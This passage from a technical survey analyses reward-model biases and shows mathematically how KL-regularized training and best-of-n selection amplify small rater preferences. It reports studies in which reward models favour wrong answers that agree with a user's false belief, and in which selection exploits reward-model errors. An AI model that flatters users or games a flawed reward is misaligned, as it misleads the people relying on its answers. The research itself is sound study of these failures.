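A reward model's preference for lists is a problem only to the extent that people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their counterfactual pairs to compare human majority votes with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

The average correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the traits as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of human ones, which compares only the sizes of the correlations. Their signs are opposite, so the models were not exaggerating a human preference on these pairs.

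Results differed widely between traits, which the averages don't show. The reward models scored the more structured version, usually a list, higher 89.5% of the time. People preferred it about as often and mostly on the same pairs, so the models' higher scores for lists may accurately reflect human taste, at least for the short questions in the study.

The mismatch between reward models and people is clearer for length. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, slightly less than half, but still more than twice as often as people, who chose it 20.9% of the time.

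Reward models and people chose the flattering version about equally often but disagreed on roughly 41% of individual pairs, so matching overall rates can be misleading. Choosing at random would have produced 50% disagreement. The people also disagreed with one another fairly often, so not all of the 41% is the reward models' error.

These results don't show exactly how the preferences formed. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turned slight imbalances in the Skywork labels, such as a tilt toward jargon, into stronger preferences. The shortcut explanation fits, since jargon could accompany expertise in real answers, and a model that learned to reward jargon would still reward it in a rewritten answer that adds no expertise. But the rewritten answers were also more exaggerated than most of the training data, so the models may just have generalized badly to unfamiliar text.

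### What tests from 2026 show

Some newer reward models have gone too far in the other direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For each school math problem in a set, they had a language model write a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, averaging 184 and 171 words, then pad the correct answer to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one just as often when the correct one is padded.

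Answer length affected the accuracy of all five reward models. An older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have caused the reversal.

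The link between length and reward was also weaker than in the earlier studies. Across 64 answers to each prompt, the correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute size over the five reward models, compared with the 0.72 Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.10 means the longer of two answers scores higher about 53% of the time. The drop is large, but the comparison is loose because the prompts and the models writing the answers were different.

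Reward models still favor confident wording. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer was hedged this way and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were equally wrong, every model preferred the more direct one. A reward model meant to encourage honesty should prefer the hedged one, because a wrong answer is less misleading when it comes with a warning.

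The reward models also tended to favor answers that agreed with the user. On questions a model could otherwise rank correctly, a wrong suggestion in the user's message led it to favor the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but a much newer model from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%.

Reward models may favor the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical an answer was of that model than of the others, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. This could happen without any rater wanting it, if the models whose answers won most often in the training data also had recognizable habits of phrasing.

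### When style and preference conflict

Other recent tests suggest that style still strongly influences reward models in ordinary chat. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real Chatbot Arena votes in which the user rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. Five open reward models released before 2026 agreed with the user only 32.8% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

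This number overstates the problem, because the test contains only the votes that went against length and formatting. Suppose users prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and a reward model always picks it. The model would agree with users 60% of the time overall, but never in a test made up of the other 40%. The low scores show that these reward models follow style closely, but not that they follow it more closely than users do.

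RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, avoids this difficulty by using answers that differ in correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The benchmark's hard score is the accuracy on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues report an average hard score of 52.5% for the same five reward models, which is close to chance. The average was 85% on safety questions but 26% on chat questions, where the models preferred the worse but more elaborate answer about three times in four.

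This result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that newer reward models penalize wordiness, because a reward model can penalize padding in a finished math solution and still favor a fuller answer to an open question. One of the five models, with 1.7 billion parameters, belonged to the Skywork V2 family, as did three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested. It agreed with users on only 22.9% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. Many of the chat pairs also differed in formatting as well as length. Given these differences between the tasks, a single figure for "length bias" may not carry over from one to another.

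A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still get the size of the score gaps wrong. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can agree on every ranking yet produce different policies, because the KL penalty is weighed against the size of the reward, not its rank. If one model favors the bulleted egg answer by 0.02 and the other by 2, a test that only checks which version scores higher gives the same result for both. Correlation also misses differences in scale, since multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged.

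## Why optimization enlarges a small reward gap

The standard objective gives an exact formula for how common a trait becomes after optimization. By this formula, a trait that 55% of raters prefer can appear in more than 90% of the model's answers.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and suppose training could set the probability of every possible answer freely. The objective for that prompt is

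$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the usual device for maximizing under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

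Only the reward and the logarithm differ from one answer to the next. The logarithm must therefore equal $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to derive DPO. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had.

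A zero derivative doesn't prove that this policy is the best one. Shapira and colleagues prove it with an identity that holds for any policy $\pi$. (They use β for the inverse of the β used here, so their formulas appear below in converted form.)

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, and any other policy lowers the objective by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

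To compare two answers, divide one probability by the other, which cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, however small the KL coefficient β is. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.1, optimization multiplies the ratio by 2.7 in favor of the higher-reward answer. A difference of 0.2 multiplies it by 7.4. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They conclude that a policy loses variety because of the objective, whichever algorithm optimizes it. The amplification of stylistic traits also follows from the objective, so even a perfect optimizer would produce it.

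### A yes-or-no trait

Suppose the model can answer the egg question confidently ("Six minutes for a runny yolk") or with a hedge ("Probably around six minutes"). Suppose also that confidence adds a constant $d$ to the reward and that the two groups of answers are otherwise alike. Adding up $\pi^*$ over all the confident answers and over all the hedged ones gives the new odds. If $p$ is the base rate of confident answers and $p^*$ the trained rate, then

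$$\log \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{d}{\beta}$$

Optimization raises the log-odds of the trait by $d/\beta$. If raters choose the confident version 55% of the time, $d$ is 0.20. With a base rate of 20%, the trained rates are:

| β | Rise in log-odds (d/β) | Odds multiplied by | Trained rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 55 | 93% |

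The raters, the labels and the reward model are the same in all three rows. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.01, fewer than one answer in a hundred million would be hedged.

Slocum and colleagues express the same result as a power. Since $d$ is the log-odds of the raters' choice, optimization multiplies the trait's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, and the reference policy writes both equally often, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 become odds of about a million to 1 in the optimized policy.

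Much smaller majorities can have large effects too. A 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, which at β = 0.01 raises a trait's frequency from 20% to 93%. With no penalty, a policy that maximizes reward would always give the answer that 51% prefer, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

The penalty allows such large moves because it grows slowly. Suppose the policy currently writes confident answers at rate $q$. Shifting one more percentage point of probability to them always earns $0.01d$ in reward, and it adds

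$$0.01\,\beta\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

to the penalty. The optimum is where the two amounts are equal. Going from 20% to 65% raises the log-odds by only 2, so at β = 0.1 the penalty doesn't catch up with a reward gap of 0.20 until the rate reaches 65%.

These numbers assume a reward measured in log-odds. If developers halve every score before training, the gap falls to 0.10, and the trained rate at β = 0.1 is about 41%.

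### Whether the policy should match the raters

If the reference policy wrote confident answers half the time and β were 1, the trained rate would be 55%, the same as the raters' share. The two generally differ. With a base rate of 20%, the trained rate is 23% at β = 1 and passes 55% as β falls below about 0.13.

Xiao and colleagues call this mismatch an algorithmic bias, because it remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Slocum and colleagues trace it to the KL penalty's two functions, which are to keep the policy close to the reference and to keep its answers varied. If the term for variety has its own weight $\alpha$, the trained log-odds of the trait become

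$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha} \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{d}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the raters' preference keeps its original size for any $\beta$. The standard penalty sets $\alpha = \beta$, so lowering $\beta$ to weaken the pull toward the reference also magnifies the preference.

But matching the raters would often be a bad goal. If 80% of them pick the answer with the right boiling time, a model that gives the right time in 80% of its answers is worse than one that always gives it. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should know about it without repeating it half the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that when raters disagree mainly because some make mistakes, favoring the majority removes errors much as a vote does.

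The exponential weighting amplifies raters' slight stylistic preferences as well as their good judgment. If being correct adds 2 units of reward and sounding confident adds 0.20, then at β = 0.1 the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 20 and those of a confident one by 2. The policy becomes almost always correct and also sounds much more confident. This is better than an untrained model, but raters who only slightly preferred confident wording did not ask for such a large increase in confidence.

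Style has most influence when the candidate answers are about equally good, because no difference in quality outweighs it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, study a preference for typical text, meaning text that a language model finds probable before any preference training. In 6,874 pairs whose answers raters had marked as equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. If the reward includes a bonus of $a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for typicality, then among equally good answers the best policy is

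$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 + a/\beta}$$

When $a$ and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and two wordings that the reference policy uses 60% and 40% of the time shift to 69% and 31%. Lowering β to 0.05 shifts them to 77% and 23%. The study's estimates of $a$ are 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the language model used to measure typicality. They are based on per-token averages, so they can't be used directly in a formula for whole answers.

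### Length

Length varies continuously, but the same weighting applies. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt have roughly normally distributed lengths, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each extra token adds $w$ to the reward. Multiplying the bell curve by the exponential weight and completing the square gives

$$e^{-(L-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{wL/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(L-\mu-w\sigma^2/\beta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

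This is the same bell curve moved to the right. Its mean rises by

$$\frac{w\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

If $\sigma = 60$ tokens and $w = 0.002$, two random answers differ by about 68 tokens on average, so the reward difference for a typical pair is 0.14. Raters with that preference would choose the longer answer about 53% of the time, a weaker preference for length than Singhal and colleagues found in any of their three datasets. Optimization at β = 0.1 would raise the mean length by 72 tokens, so a model that averaged 150 tokens would average 222, and about 88% of its answers would be longer than the old average. The rise would be 7 tokens at β = 1 and 144 at β = 0.05.

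The increase in mean length is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. With the same reward per token and β = 0.1, mean length grows by less than 5 tokens if the standard deviation is 15 tokens, and by 288 if it is 120. The penalty for moving the mean by $\Delta$ tokens is $\beta\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so the same shift incurs a smaller penalty when lengths vary more. A policy that sometimes writes 220-token answers can raise its mean length by writing them more often, while a policy that nearly always writes about 150 tokens has to produce answers it previously almost never gave.

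The rise is proportional to $\sigma^2$ when the reward per token, $w$, is fixed. If raters instead choose the longer answer in a typical pair 53% of the time however much lengths vary, then $w$ is smaller when lengths vary more. The rise is then proportional to $\sigma$, so traits that vary widely still change the most.

The relevant spread is the variation in length among answers to the same prompt, because the objective compares the trained policy with the reference policy prompt by prompt. A model may write 20 words about boiling an egg and 2,000 about the French Revolution, but if its egg answers are all about 20 words long, the long history essays don't reduce the penalty for lengthening the egg answers.

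### The general rule

Both examples are cases of a theorem by Shapira and colleagues. They prove it in a paper about agreement with users' false beliefs, but it covers any behavior that a number can describe. Let $g(y)$ be that number, such as 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, or a count of emojis. For a given prompt, the change in the average of $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

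The average of $g$ under the best policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, because that policy reweights the reference answers by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The average under the reference policy equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, because $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The difference between the two numerators is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in reference answers with a high weight $e^{r/\beta}$. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n sampling.

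For a yes-or-no trait, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among reference answers with the trait and $m_0$ the average among those without it. The theorem then becomes

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

In the egg example at β = 0.1, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 and $m_1$ is 7.4 times $m_0$. The formula gives a rise of 45 percentage points, matching the increase from 20% to 65% in the table.

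### Weak optimization and the mean gap

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change in the trait rate is approximately

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,d}{\beta}$$

where $d$ is now the reward gap and no longer has to be the same for every answer. Under weak enough optimization, a trait spreads if its reward gap is positive and recedes if the gap is negative. No other feature of the scores affects the direction. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

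For the egg example, the approximation gives 23% at β = 1, which is correct. At β = 0.1 it gives 52%, but the exact rate is 65%. With a base rate of 50% and β = 0.05, it would give a rate of 150%, which is impossible.

Across many prompts, whether optimization makes a feature more common depends on the average covariance, which weights each prompt's reward gap by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the feature's probability under the reference policy. Suppose a reward model scores bulleted responses 0.2 higher on how-to questions, where the reference policy uses bullets 20% of the time, and 0.5 lower on requests for poems, where it uses them 0.1% of the time. With equal numbers of each request, the plain average of the gaps is −0.15. But the weighted gap is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 for how-to questions and only about −0.0005 for poems. Bullets therefore become more common overall, because the reference policy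 writes almost no bulleted poems for optimization to remove.

### Rare and nearly universal traits

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%. Every base rate gets the same rise in log-odds, but that rise corresponds to very different numbers of percentage points. For a gap of 0.20:

| Base rate | Trained rate at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
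| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

Shapira and colleagues argue that when the reference policy almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, the small factor effectively eliminates amplification. The table supports this at moderate optimization strengths, but when β is 0.05, a trait that starts at 1% reaches 36%. Strong enough optimization can make a rare trait common, although a trait that the reference policy never produces will stay absent.

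### How rare high scores reverse the direction

The formula with $d/\beta$ assumes that the trait adds the same amount to every answer's reward. If it doesn't, strong optimization can change the trait's frequency in the opposite direction from weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every answer with the trait scores 1, while answers without it usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher.

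For the egg question, suppose every confident answer scores 1. Of the hedged answers, 99% score 0, and the other 1% score 2 because they explain how the time depends on the size of the egg. The reward gap strongly favors confidence, at 0.98. Starting from a base rate of 20%, the share of confident answers is:

| β | Trained rate of confident answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
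| 0.1 | 0.1% |

At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 1. This more than makes up for its rarity, so the trained policy gives the excellent hedged answer almost every time. The reversal improves the answers in this case, but the same weighting would also spread a bad trait that lowers the score on average and appears in a few very high-scoring answers.

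The reversal doesn't require such an extreme distribution. If the rewards of answers with and without the trait follow bell curves with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_0$, the rise in log-odds is

$$\frac{d}{\beta} + \frac{s_1^2 - s_0^2}{2\beta^2}$$

The second term grows faster than the first as β shrinks. Suppose $d$ is still 0.20, but the scores of confident answers have a standard deviation of 0.50 and those of hedged answers 0.55. At β = 1, the share of confident answers rises from 20% to 23%, but at β = 0.1 it falls to about 12%. A reward gap measured on the reference policy's answers therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only under weak optimization. Under strong optimization, the direction also depends on which answers get the very highest scores.

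### How real training departs from the formula

Real training only approximates the exact optimum. PPO runs for a limited number of steps, and the objective only weakly penalizes falling short, since at β = 0.1 a policy one nat away from the best one loses only 0.1 units of reward. A run that stops early will usually have shifted a trait only part of the way, so the trained rates above overstate the shift. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can't remove the bias entirely, because training still moves the policy toward a biased target.

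More training steps can have some of the same effect as a smaller β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes idealized training on reward alone and finds that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes linearly over training. The reward objective pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring answer, and a KL penalty only opposes that push. If the penalty is too weak to matter during a run, the number of steps largely determines how far the trait spreads.

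Language models also can't represent every distribution over answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the effect of this limit with very simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one. Training eight randomly initialized models with a light KL penalty made almost every output pass the reward's check. But the policies concentrated on a few outputs and moved away from the ideal distribution, even though other policies of the same kind were closer to it. So limited capacity can make a policy narrower than the formula predicts. Modern language models are far more flexible, and it is unclear how much this problem affects them.

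Some recipes replace the reference policy with the current policy during training, which repeats the effect. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns about this for image generators. Each new round starts from the rate the last one reached, so the increases in log-odds add up. Two full rounds at β = 0.1 raise the share of egg answers from 20% to 65% and then to 93%, which is also where a single round at β = 0.05 ends.

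The amplification can also depend on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO still favors the better-rewarded answer but reweights the reference policy by a different function, so $d/\beta$ does not give the size of the change.

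The theory also assumes unlimited preference data. With limited data, optimization also divides chance errors in the reward gap by β. Suppose raters have no preference for confident answers. With 100 independent labels, a 55–45 split could easily occur by chance, and a policy trained on it at β = 0.1 would go from 20% to 65% confident answers. With 10,000 labels, a typical error would raise that share only to about 23%.

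More data can't stop optimization from amplifying a real preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the chance that two answers drawn from a model are identical with the same chance for human answers, and splits the difference into a part due to imperfect fitting and a part due to the objective. With a capable enough model and successful training, more data can eliminate the first part, but the second can remain. The paper does not measure the size of either part.

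Extra labels also improve true quality slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the exponential weighting directly to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, which avoids the errors a training algorithm would introduce. The gain in true reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is strictly proportional to that quantity, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million multiplies it by only about 1.4.

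The assumption of a constant gap is probably the least realistic. Raters may like confident wording in a recipe and dislike it in a medical answer, and a reward model may misjudge answers unlike any in its training data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the reward for length flattened beyond about 100 tokens. If a policy already averages 150 tokens, training it against a similar reward model would therefore lengthen its answers by much less than the 72 tokens in the worked example. Very rare high scores may also matter less in practice than in the formula, because PPO learns only from answers that the policy samples.

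## Selecting the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers from the reference policy, optimizes against a reward model without further training. Its mathematics therefore describes the actual procedure, whereas the exponential formula gives an optimum that PPO only approaches. The drawback is that best-of-16 must generate sixteen answers for every one it returns.

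### How selection reweights answers

Let $U(y)$ be the share of reference answers that score no higher than answer $y$. An answer at the 90th percentile has $U = 0.9$. In a draw of 16 it wins only if the other 15 all score lower, which happens with probability $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.21. It could turn up in any of the 16 places, so selection makes it 16 × 0.21, or about 3.3, times as likely as before. If no two answers tie, best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of every answer by

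$$n\,U(y)^{n-1}$$

Selecting the best of 16 answers makes the very best answers 16 times as likely and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. Only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely.

Shapira and colleagues use this weight to prove a counterpart to their covariance theorem. For any measurable behavior $g$, the change in its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{n-1}\big)$$

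A trait therefore spreads if it is overrepresented among the highest-ranked answers, and these make up a smaller fraction of all answers as n grows.

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, whereas training also depends on the scale of the scores. Two reward models that rank all answers identically will therefore select the same answer from every batch.

The KL divergence follows from the same weight. It is the average logarithm of the weight over the selected answers, whose $U$ values have density $nu^{n-1}$:

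$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The drift formula given earlier reaches 5.93 nats for n = 1,024. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence, because tied or repeated answers reduce it. In the paper's simplest example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, and one always scores higher. The true divergence is then at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n.

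The bound is nearly exact for answers of several sentences. The paper shows that the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no single wording of the egg answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats.

### When the trait decides the score and when it only helps

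Suppose again that the reference policy uses bullets in 20% of its egg answers. In the extreme case, the reward model looks at nothing else, so every bulleted answer beats every plain one. The user then gets a plain answer only if all n draws are plain, and the rate of bullets is

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

This is 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16.

Now suppose that bullets add 0.2 to the score, as they would if 55% of raters preferred them, but that scores also vary for other reasons, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among answers with a score of $x$, measured from the average plain answer, the odds of bullets are the original odds multiplied by

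$$e^{0.2x - 0.02}$$

The best of 16 answers typically scores about 1.8, which multiplies the odds by 1.4 and brings the rate of bullets to 26%. The best of 1,024 scores about 3.3, which brings the rate to 32%. The best of a million would bring it only to about 40%, because the best score in a batch rises slowly as the batch grows.

| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Bullets alone decide the score | Other scores vary by 0.5 | Other scores vary by 1 |
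|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 59% | 27% | 23% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 97% | 33% | 26% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | nearly 100% | 47% | 32% |

The reward for bullets is 0.2 in both of the last two columns. The spread of the other scores limits the amplification, because a plain answer that is good in some other way can easily make up a deficit of 0.2. The amplification therefore depends on the reward gap divided by that spread. If a reward model barely distinguishes good egg answers from bad ones, bullets have more influence on which answer is selected, even if the bonus for them is small.

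The KL divergence of the whole policy is a poor measure of how much any one trait has changed. At n = 16, with a spread of 1, the policy has moved 1.84 nats, but the increase in answers with bullets from 20% to 26% accounts for only about 0.01 of them. The rest comes from favoring answers that score well for other reasons.

Best-of-n is also mild compared with training under common KL penalties. For the same bell-curve scores, the exact optimum uses bullets in 26% of answers when β is about 0.58 and 32% when β is about 0.31. At β = 0.1 the share is 65%, but that optimum is roughly 50 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-n would need about 10²² draws to move that far. Real scores don't follow a bell curve that far out, and real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, so the difference is smaller in practice.

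### Rare answers with very high scores

Best-of-n selection can also make a style rarer even though it scores higher on average, but this takes a large n. In an earlier example, confident answers scored higher on average, but the scores of hedged answers varied slightly more, and training at β = 0.1 made confident answers rarer. Under best-of-n, the share of confident answers rises from 20% to about 28% near n = 30, then slips to 26% at n = 1,024. It falls below 20% only when n reaches the tens of thousands.

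A more practical concern is that the reward model may give its highest scores to bad answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that a larger n can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a bizarre layout that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-16 would return such an answer 1.6% of the time, which a developer might never notice, but best-of-1,024 would return one 64% of the time.

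Ranking a large sample of answers and looking at the top can show what selection will favor. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) scores 50 answers per prompt and averages the length at each rank. If the top-ranked answers are longer than the rest, best-of-50 will lengthen the model's answers. The ranking is more informative than the reward gap alone, which averages over many answers that selection would never return.

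### A test on mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of selection on one trait, agreement with a user's false belief. They added a wrong suggestion to factual questions. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and writes, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

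For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

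Next, they divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model, this time without instructing it to agree with or correct the user. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others.

The sign of the gap predicted the direction of the change even though the gap was an average over answers that other models had been instructed to write, while selection depends on the top-ranked answers. This suggests that rare high scores did not reverse the direction often enough to matter in this test. It also means that one reward model can make a chatbot more agreeable on some questions and more willing to correct people on others, which an overall rate would hide.

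The reward models may have responded partly to style. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more assured than one written to correct them, and Shapira and colleagues did not match the two groups for length or tone. The experiment is still good evidence that a measured gap predicts the effect of selection, but it is weaker evidence that agreement itself causes the gap.

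### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-n with the reward models they had deliberately biased toward formatting. They sampled answers to AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback prompts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. With a reward model biased toward both formats, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

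These increases are modest for such a biased reward model. On pairs of answers that were identical apart from formatting, it scored the bold version higher 83% of the time and the list version higher 80% of the time. If bold text alone had decided the winner, and every prompt had the same rate of bold answers, doubling n would have raised the share of winners with bold text from 42.8% to 67%.

One possible explanation is that real candidates differ in much more than formatting, and these other differences also spread out their scores. Another is that the use of bold text varies between prompts. If the model always uses bold text for recipes and never for one-line translations, selecting among candidates for the same prompt can't change how often bold text appears. Telling the two explanations apart would require the rate of bold text for each prompt and the spread of scores.

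The rates also rose with the reward model that Zhang and colleagues had trained without any examples of these formats, even though it had almost no direct preference for lists. Lists could still have spread if they tended to appear in answers the reward model favored for other reasons, such as thoroughness. The covariance in the theorem includes any such association, whether or not the reward model responds to the list itself.

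### The longest of eight

Singhal and colleagues ran best-of-n with length as the only criterion, drawing eight answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and keeping the longest. The average length of the kept answers is the upper limit on average length for best-of-8, because no reward model can pick an answer longer than the longest of the eight.

A reward model that only partly follows length should land below the ceiling. If scores and lengths follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, selection by reward lengthens answers by ρ times as much as selection by length. The correlations given earlier for these three reward models therefore provide a rough estimate of what ordinary best-of-8 would do:

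| Dataset | Before | Best-of-8 by reward (estimate) | Longest of 8 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 130 | 141 | 230 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 228 | 249 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 98 | 117 | 94 |

On WebGPT, PPO lengthened answers more than three times as much as choosing the longest of eight did. On Stack Exchange, the two methods produced similar lengths, but the starting answers were already near the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them. On RLCD, the longest of eight was much longer than the PPO average, which is close to the estimate for selection by reward.

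Choosing the longest answer did little to improve quality. AI judges preferred it to an ordinary answer 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, neither clearly different from chance, and 57% on Stack Exchange. The judges may themselves have favored longer answers, which makes the first two results more surprising.

### Larger n in a recent test

Liu and colleagues measured how answer length changed as n grew, using two small language models and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Of the reward models in their Chatbot Arena test, this one matched users' choices least often when they had rejected the longer answer, so amplification should be relatively likely with it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each selected answer was unnecessarily verbose.

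| Policy | n | Average words | Judged too verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 | 64% |
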